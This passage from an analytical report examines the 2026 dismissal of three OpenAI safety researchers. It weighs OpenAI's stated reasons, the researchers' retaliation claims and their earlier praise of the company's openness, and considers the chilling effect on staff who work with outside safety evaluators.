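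They also praised the company's earlier culture, writing that until the week of the dismissals staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They had just lost their jobs and had little reason to flatter OpenAI, so this is fairly good evidence that its safety staff could speak freely inside the company more than two years after the exit terms changed.

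OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). It had earlier said its investigation found a pattern of misconduct in handling confidential information, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported. According to NPR, the researchers called these reasons pretexts and said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders.

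All three had signed Pacing the Frontier by name, but so had hundreds of colleagues who kept their jobs, so the signatures are unlikely to be why the three lost theirs. Their contacts with outside safety organisations are a more plausible reason, and both sides agree that the contacts were part of the dispute. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who work with outside evaluators know that three people lost their jobs but don't know exactly what to avoid doing to keep their own.
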